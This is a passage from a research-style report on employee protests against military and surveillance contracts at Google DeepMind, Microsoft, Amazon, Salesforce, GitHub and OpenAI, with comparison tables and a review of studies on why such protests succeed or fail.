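Even if the unions win, they may get no say over the Pentagon agreement. Britain's compulsory procedure normally covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind argues that its staff cannot use it to negotiate which contracts the company accepts. A right to refuse military projects would probably require Google's consent. The organisers hope Google will agree because DeepMind's researchers are scarce and the company worries about losing them.

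Another union, Prospect, gained access to Google's British offices in November. In *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, Stan (2026) attributes this to a new law on workplace access, so it doesn't count as an achievement of the protests.

### Resignations and the right to criticise

René Mayrhofer, a senior engineer on Android security, wrote in a farewell note to colleagues on 18 May that he was a pacifist and had long ago decided not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* notes that, unlike many colleagues, he did not depend on Google for his income, because he was also a professor in Austria. Turner left on 9 June without another job. In October two more DeepMind employees, the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work.

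Dean left in August, after Turner publicly asked how Dean could stay without breaking his pledge. Turner welcomed the departure but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. Several other prominent researchers left at the same time, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) connects the upheaval to problems in developing Google's models.

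None of these resignations is known to have changed the agreement. They came after Google had signed it, when threats to leave could no longer prevent it. They may also have made the remaining staff less likely to protest. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) excerpts a BBC interview in which a current employee described a possible "changing of the guard", with people who had joined for DeepMind's "original mission" leaving and others at the start of their careers replacing them.

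Liguori's resignation helped win one concession. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway and made the terms public. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that other staff also challenged the clause. In early November a Google executive told British employees that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving.

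Google also eased the terms for new recruits. It says it does not apply the restriction to former staff, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but employees with older contracts want it to change the wording too. Steinhorn reports that the company is considering this.

Until it does, former employees have to rely on an announcement, and Google had already withdrawn its public pledge on weapons. The assurance also does little for current employees who are afraid to speak. But staff can't object to a contract they have never heard about, and they might hear about it from former colleagues who can talk freely.

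### Ending a contract and ending the work

The protests had different effects on the contracts, on Google's policies, on the choice of supplier and on the protesters.

| Protest | Contract or project ended | Policy changed | Work moved to another supplier | Protesters punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Yes, Google did not renew it | Yes, though Google removed the main limits in 2025 | Yes, largely to Palantir | No known dismissals over the petition |
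| Dragonfly, 2018 | Yes, though staff were not the only critics | No specific rule | No | No known dismissals over the letter |
| Nimbus, 2024 | No | No | No | About 50 dismissed |
| Gemini for the Pentagon, 2026 | No | Not on military work, but Google relaxed its limits on criticism | No | No known dismissals, but staff report fear of retaliation |

If Google had refused in 2026, the Pentagon would probably still have had plenty of other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Several of Google's rivals also sell models similar to Gemini.

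Turner hoped to influence the rest of the industry as well as Google. He thought that if Google had joined Anthropic in refusing, the two companies could have set a precedent. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that current language models were too large and slow to run a drone, but that the agreement would make it normal to hand over much more capable systems with few conditions.

This is a reasonable case for protesting even when a competitor will take the work, but it depends on several firms refusing together. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms by the time Google signed, and employees at one company could do little about that.

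Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest in February came closest to a repeat of Maven, but it happened two months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Turner thought the withdrawal showed that Google's ethics review could still stop some projects. He doubted that the review could do so under the Gemini agreement, because reviewers can't assess the harm of uses they will never learn about.

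### Did "AI for good" delay concern or prompt it?

Google's portrayal of itself as benevolent seems to have helped some employees trust the company for longer, and to have given them words for their complaint once they stopped trusting it.

Liguori is the clearest example. She told the Intercept that she had joined DeepMind because it was "a dream company" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She worked on making electricity grids more efficient, in a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI. She told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined in May 2023, although the deal was two years old and the leaked training materials had been public for almost a year.

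She learned more about it on maternity leave. Soon after returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team, "How can we do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus?" A senior manager refused to let her raise the subject in a team meeting. She began posting news articles in internal channels, and found that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for "aggressive language". She later described her own project as "building the nice face of the devil".

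Liguori's phrase suggests that the good work had drawn attention away from the rest of the company's business. This is closer to direct evidence than critics of "AI for good" projects usually have, because it comes from someone inside such a team. But Liguori was judging her job in hindsight. She may have known little at first because her research laboratory in London was far removed from a cloud contract in Israel. A new engineer on a team with no such mission might have known just as little.

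The researcher who told Beatrice Nolan of "a pride in doing AI for good" felt the situation had changed "suddenly". Yet Google had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, removed its weapons pledge in 2025, and was already supplying AI for the Pentagon's unclassified work. Someone less proud of the company might have expected the classified agreement. Google's secrecy about the agreement also helps explain the surprise, but not why people overlooked the earlier changes, which were public.

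The best evidence of delay comes from Turner's account. Throughout March, senior managers told him not to worry, saying that Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not agree to "all lawful use". He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would agree, citing Google's past compliance with government demands and its exposure to antitrust cases. As far as he could tell, he persuaded nobody. According to IBTimes UK, Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had also encouraged worried staff to trust its leadership.

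If Turner describes these managers fairly, they knew how the Pentagon might use the model but expected somebody to prevent it because they thought well of Google's leaders. This differs from the affect heuristic, which would have made the military uses seem less dangerous. The managers may also have been trying to calm a persistent colleague, and people who thought a deal was likely had little to gain by saying so.

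The same ideals were useful to the protesters. The signatories of the April letter wrote that they wanted AI to "benefit humanity". A DeepMind employee hoped that the union would help executives stand up for what they had "preached and publicly endorsed" for two decades. Turner relied on more specific commitments. The shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. Turner could ask named executives how they reconciled such promises with the new agreement, a question that would have made little sense if the company had never made such promises.

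But the employees' concern rarely seems to have started with the framing. Turner acted after the January shootings, Liguori after watching the war in Gaza as the parent of a newborn, and Mayrhofer because he had long been a pacifist. They might have objected at any employer, as we would expect if Google's reputation for doing good had attracted people who were already idealists.

By the time she resigned, Liguori had stopped asking Google to be the company it said it was. In her farewell letter, which Biddle quotes, she wrote that AI might decarbonise grids and benefit humanity in a "fantasy world", but that racing to deploy it in the real world would do more harm than good.

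## How did protests at other technology firms end, and what explains the outcomes?

Most protests at Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and OpenAI left the disputed contract in place. Staff got part of what they wanted on face recognition at Amazon only after street protests, and on Israeli surveillance at Microsoft only after a newspaper investigation.

### Border enforcement

In the summer of 2018, as Google was giving up Maven, the Trump administration's separation of migrant families prompted letters at several companies. Two Microsoft employees gave their chief executive, Satya Nadella, a petition to cancel a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) reports that the petition had more than 300,000 signatures, about 500 of them from staff. At Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer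 records, more than 650 employees asked Marc Benioff to reconsider a contract with Customs and Border Protection.

Nadella and Benioff both joined their staff in condemning the separations, but they said their products played no part in them and kept the contracts with the agencies. Salesforce also set up an office for the ethical use of its technology.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had even less to lose. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes how hundreds of GitHub employees and more than 700 outside developers asked the company to drop ICE as a customer in 2019. GitHub's chief executive refused, though he said the sale was worth less than $200,000, so money can hardly have been the reason. He may have worried that if he dropped one government customer, staff would soon ask him to drop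 another.

### An army headset

In February 2019, 290 of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees signed a letter opposing a $479 million contract to adapt the company's augmented-reality headset for the US Army. They objected that the headset was meant to make soldiers more lethal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied within days that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

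Microsoft kept the contract, and in 2021 the Army agreed to a much larger one, worth up to $22 billion. The defence company Anduril took over the programme in 2025 after years of technical problems unrelated to the letter.

Microsoft had also ignored an anonymous staff letter in October 2018 asking it not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's huge cloud-computing contract. Google dropped out of the bidding that month.

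### Face recognition for the police

In June 2018 about 500 Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling face recognition to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, whose software ICE used. They cited a report by the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon kept selling face recognition to the police for two years.

In June 2020, tens of millions of Americans protested against the police killing of George Floyd. IBM announced that it would stop selling face recognition software, and within days Amazon suspended police use of its own software for a year. It extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021. Amazon continued to host Palantir, although employees had again demanded in 2019 that it stop.

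Boag and colleagues treat this as the success of a long campaign, in which researchers had shown that the software made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin. They argue that when the street protests came, executives adopted a solution that activists had already prepared. This is plausible, but it is impossible to say how much the staff letter added, since IBM acted first and the 500 signatures were from Amazon.

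Microsoft employees who had seen the police response to the protests asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request, but soon stopped supplying face recognition to police forces. Its executives, like Amazon's, dropped an embarrassing product while continuing to do business with the customer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The campaign No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform, wants the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr, one of the campaign's founders, the day after he organised a vigil on the company's campus in October 2024. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

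On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later and hired an outside law firm to conduct it. Protesters set up an encampment at the company's headquarters, and on 26 August some of them occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Police arrested seven people, according to LeadDev, an online publication for software engineers. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that Microsoft, citing serious breaches of company policy, fired two employees who had joined the sit-in and two who had joined the encampment.

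A month later, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers examined only Microsoft's own business records, because the company does not read customers' files in such investigations. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

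Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. He acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue but did not mention the protests, though he was unlikely to credit people the company had just fired. The timing also suggests that the newspaper mattered more than the protests, since the second review began before the sit-in. But the Guardian had used leaked Microsoft documents as well as Israeli sources, so some insiders had probably helped to produce the story that led the company to act.

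The decision did little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian later reported, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The company is also tightening the reviews it does before signing national security contracts, and has opened a channel for staff to report suspected breaches of company policy anonymously. The channel offers little to an employee who objects to a contract that complies with that policy.

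The campaign at Microsoft has not ended. The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026), which carries the organisers' account, describes protests at the company's annual developer conference for the third year running. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported in August that the organisers were still making the same demand.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

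OpenAI responded faster in 2026, when its staff and customers protested its acceptance of the "any lawful purpose" clause that Anthropic had refused. Within days, Sam Altman said the company would add a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its models. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, still resigned a few days later, objecting that the company had announced the deal before settling its limits.

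OpenAI kept the contract, and its wording still leaves what counts as intentional open to dispute. But experts Nolan consulted thought the terms were stricter than Google's, partly because OpenAI did not seem to have promised to adjust its safety filters on request. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so it is unclear how much the staff contributed to the outcome.

| Protest | Main demand | Known scale | Company response | Result |
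|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | Cancel ICE contract | About 500 staff | Condemned family separation, denied involvement | Contract kept |
| Salesforce, 2018 | Reconsider border agency contract | More than 650 staff | Condemned family separation, opened an ethics office | Contract kept |
| Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling face recognition to police, stop hosting Palantir | About 500 staff | No change for two years | Police use suspended in 2020, Palantir still hosted |
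| Microsoft, 2019 | Cancel army headset contract | 290 staff | Defended supplying elected governments | Contract kept and later enlarged |
| GitHub, 2019 | Cancel ICE contract | Hundreds of staff | Refused, although the sale was tiny | Contract kept |
| Microsoft, from 2024 | End all ties with Israeli military | No reliable count | Dismissals and two reviews | Some services to one unit ended in 2025 |
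| OpenAI, 2026 | No single demand | At least one senior resignation | Apology | Contract kept with added limits |

### How researchers have compared protests

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed prominent cases from 2013 to 2019 and conducted anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. He attributed the activists' successes to a shared culture and the scarcity of AI specialists. In one case, 50 academics boycotted a South Korean university that was working with an arms company, and the university soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

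Belfield chose his cases to illustrate the range of activism, so they cannot show how often it works. Boag and colleagues also object that he does not explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected cases more systematically. They searched news archives for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee", and accepted tips from the public. Of the more than 300 collective actions they found from 2010 to 2020, 25 involved AI, and ten of those opposed particular corporate contracts. They used these cases to study how workers justify having a say over AI, and did not calculate a success rate. Some workers said the technology harmed them directly, some that they should control what they build, and others that they understood its dangers better than their managers did.

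Using the same archive, Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions over ethical issues. Almost half were letters or petitions, and only 11 were protest strikes. They concluded that small minorities of staff won several early campaigns, but that companies then learned to wait out a few weeks of bad press.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, also included people acting alone. He found 153 actions in 11,859 newspaper articles about Google and Microsoft. Of these, 33 were anonymous leaks and 22 concerned war or Palestine. Reported actions at both firms peaked in the late 2010s, but the archive's count kept rising, to nearly 70 in 2021, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law. The archive covers many more companies, so protest may have spread to other companies while declining at these two. Abdalla notes that newspapers may simply have lost interest.

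All these counts miss quiet protests. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's archive includes only protests that involved at least two workers and were reported in the news, so it leaves out an engineer who asks to change teams and a petition that management rejects without press coverage. It can also miss successes. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest would have looked like an ordinary business decision if reporters hadn't seen the records. Because of these gaps, the archive can't show whether protests usually fail.

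Sources give different signature counts for the Maven letter, the best-known protest, probably because people kept signing it. Belfield gives 3,000, Boag and colleagues 4,000, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan 5,000.

### Testing the explanations

In 2019 Demis Hassabis said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they were in short supply. Belfield's paper opens with this remark and cites a small British survey in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But engineers were also scarce when the protests at Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub failed.

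Managers can't tell from a signature that someone will leave, and even a refusal to work may not stop a project. In 2018, nine influential Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts. According to press reports cited by Boag and colleagues, the feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could have found others to do it.

Layoffs can't explain why the early protests failed, because most of the large layoffs came after 2021. Companies also hadn't had time to learn from the Maven protest when the border letters failed that same summer. Layoffs may well explain why fewer employees sign protest letters now.

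Protests seem more likely to succeed when the company can give up one thing without disturbing the rest of its business. Amazon withdrew one product from one group of customers, and Microsoft switched off particular subscriptions. OpenAI could not as easily separate what it sold the Pentagon from its main product, so it changed the contract's wording instead. But the army headset and GitHub's sale to ICE were also easy to separate, and the companies kept both.

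All of the protests made the news, so press exposure alone does not explain their different outcomes either. What the press revealed seems to matter more. The Guardian described a use that Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited, so executives could enforce their own rule without accepting that staff may choose the customers. Microsoft had no such rule against selling the Army a headset. Amazon had no comparable rule on face recognition, but it faced the largest street protests in decades.

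Controlling internal forums makes it harder to gather support. RTTNews (2025) reports that Nisreen Jaradat, one of the four employees Microsoft dismissed in August, had bypassed its restrictions on Palestine-related words to send a mass email. Microsoft still cut off the Israeli unit while those restrictions were in place. Such controls may have reduced the number of signatures without stopping a small group from attracting outside attention.

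Secrecy probably helped Google in 2026. OpenAI announced its agreement and faced an immediate backlash, while some of Google's staff did not know their company had signed one. But OpenAI also went first, right after Anthropic's refusal, so its deal would have attracted more attention anyway.

Rival suppliers mainly affect what a successful protest achieves, because the customer can switch to one of them, as the Israeli unit planned to do with Amazon. They can also discourage a company from giving in, since it may lose business to them. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all withdrew face recognition from police within days of each other, so none lost that business to the other two.

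Government pressure was a new factor in 2026. After the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from defence business, executives at other firms could reasonably fear the same treatment. Microsoft in 2019 and Salesforce in 2018 faced no known threat of that kind, yet both rejected their employees' demands.

Companies seem to give way when the concession is small and someone outside the company has made refusing embarrassing. This is only a reasonable guess, since there are few cases and all were chosen because they were famous.

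### Employees who support defence work

Protesters do not represent all employees. The 290 who signed the headset letter were about 0.2% of Microsoft's workforce. Most of the others may have been indifferent, afraid or unaware of the letter, but some certainly support military work. In June 2025 four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, joined the US Army Reserve as officers to advise it on technology. CSET's survey also found that most American AI professionals were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Staff who approve of a contract their company has already signed have little reason to write a letter supporting it.

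Managers argue that a few hundred employees should not decide which technology an elected government may have. This is a fair argument about national policy, because nobody elected the engineers and a soldier's safety may depend on equipment they would rather not build. Companies would also find it hard to keep government customers if they reconsidered their contracts whenever a new administration changed policy.

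But the headset's critics wanted a say in what their own employer sold, not to stop the Army from buying headsets elsewhere. Smith himself wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides what to offer its customers, as any company does. If refusing a customer is an ordinary business decision, staff can try to influence it without claiming to set national policy. Nadella's argument is also much stronger for the US Army than for the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft's American employees had no part in electing Israel's government.

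### Did firms that claimed to do good see more protest?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Abdalla found more reported actions at Google, known for the motto "Don't be evil", than at Microsoft, but that may be because journalists watch Google more closely.

The border letters allow a slightly better comparison, because they concerned the same policy in the same summer. Benioff had long presented business as a way to improve the world, and about 2% of Salesforce's staff signed, compared with roughly 0.4% of Microsoft's. This fits the idea that employees are more likely to protest when their company says it does good. But Salesforce was much smaller, which may have made organising easier, and two companies are too few to settle the question. The higher share of signatures at Salesforce did not end its contract either.

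People also protest without believing that their employer does good. Nasr told In These Times that he had never thought of Microsoft as a force for good, only as one of the "lesser evil" technology companies.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025), which found that when workers at a company protested over social issues, activism over pay and conditions became more likely six months to a year later. Tan, Luka and Mazo argue that technology workers' professional interest in socially beneficial work leads them into the social protests, which build solidarity among them and bring them into conflict with management. This suggests that a company that recruits idealists and then refuses their demands may end up with a union drive, as Google DeepMind did. But in their account, the interest in doing good is the workers' own, and it might exist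 whatever the company says about itself.

Researchers could separate the two by scoring how strongly each company claimed to benefit humanity before a controversial contract became public, then comparing the share of staff who protested at each. They would need to include companies where nobody protested, and to account for size, press coverage and how much defence work each company already had. Comparing people hired before and after a company adopted or dropped a motto would help show whether the motto changed behaviour or only attracted people who would have protested anyway.
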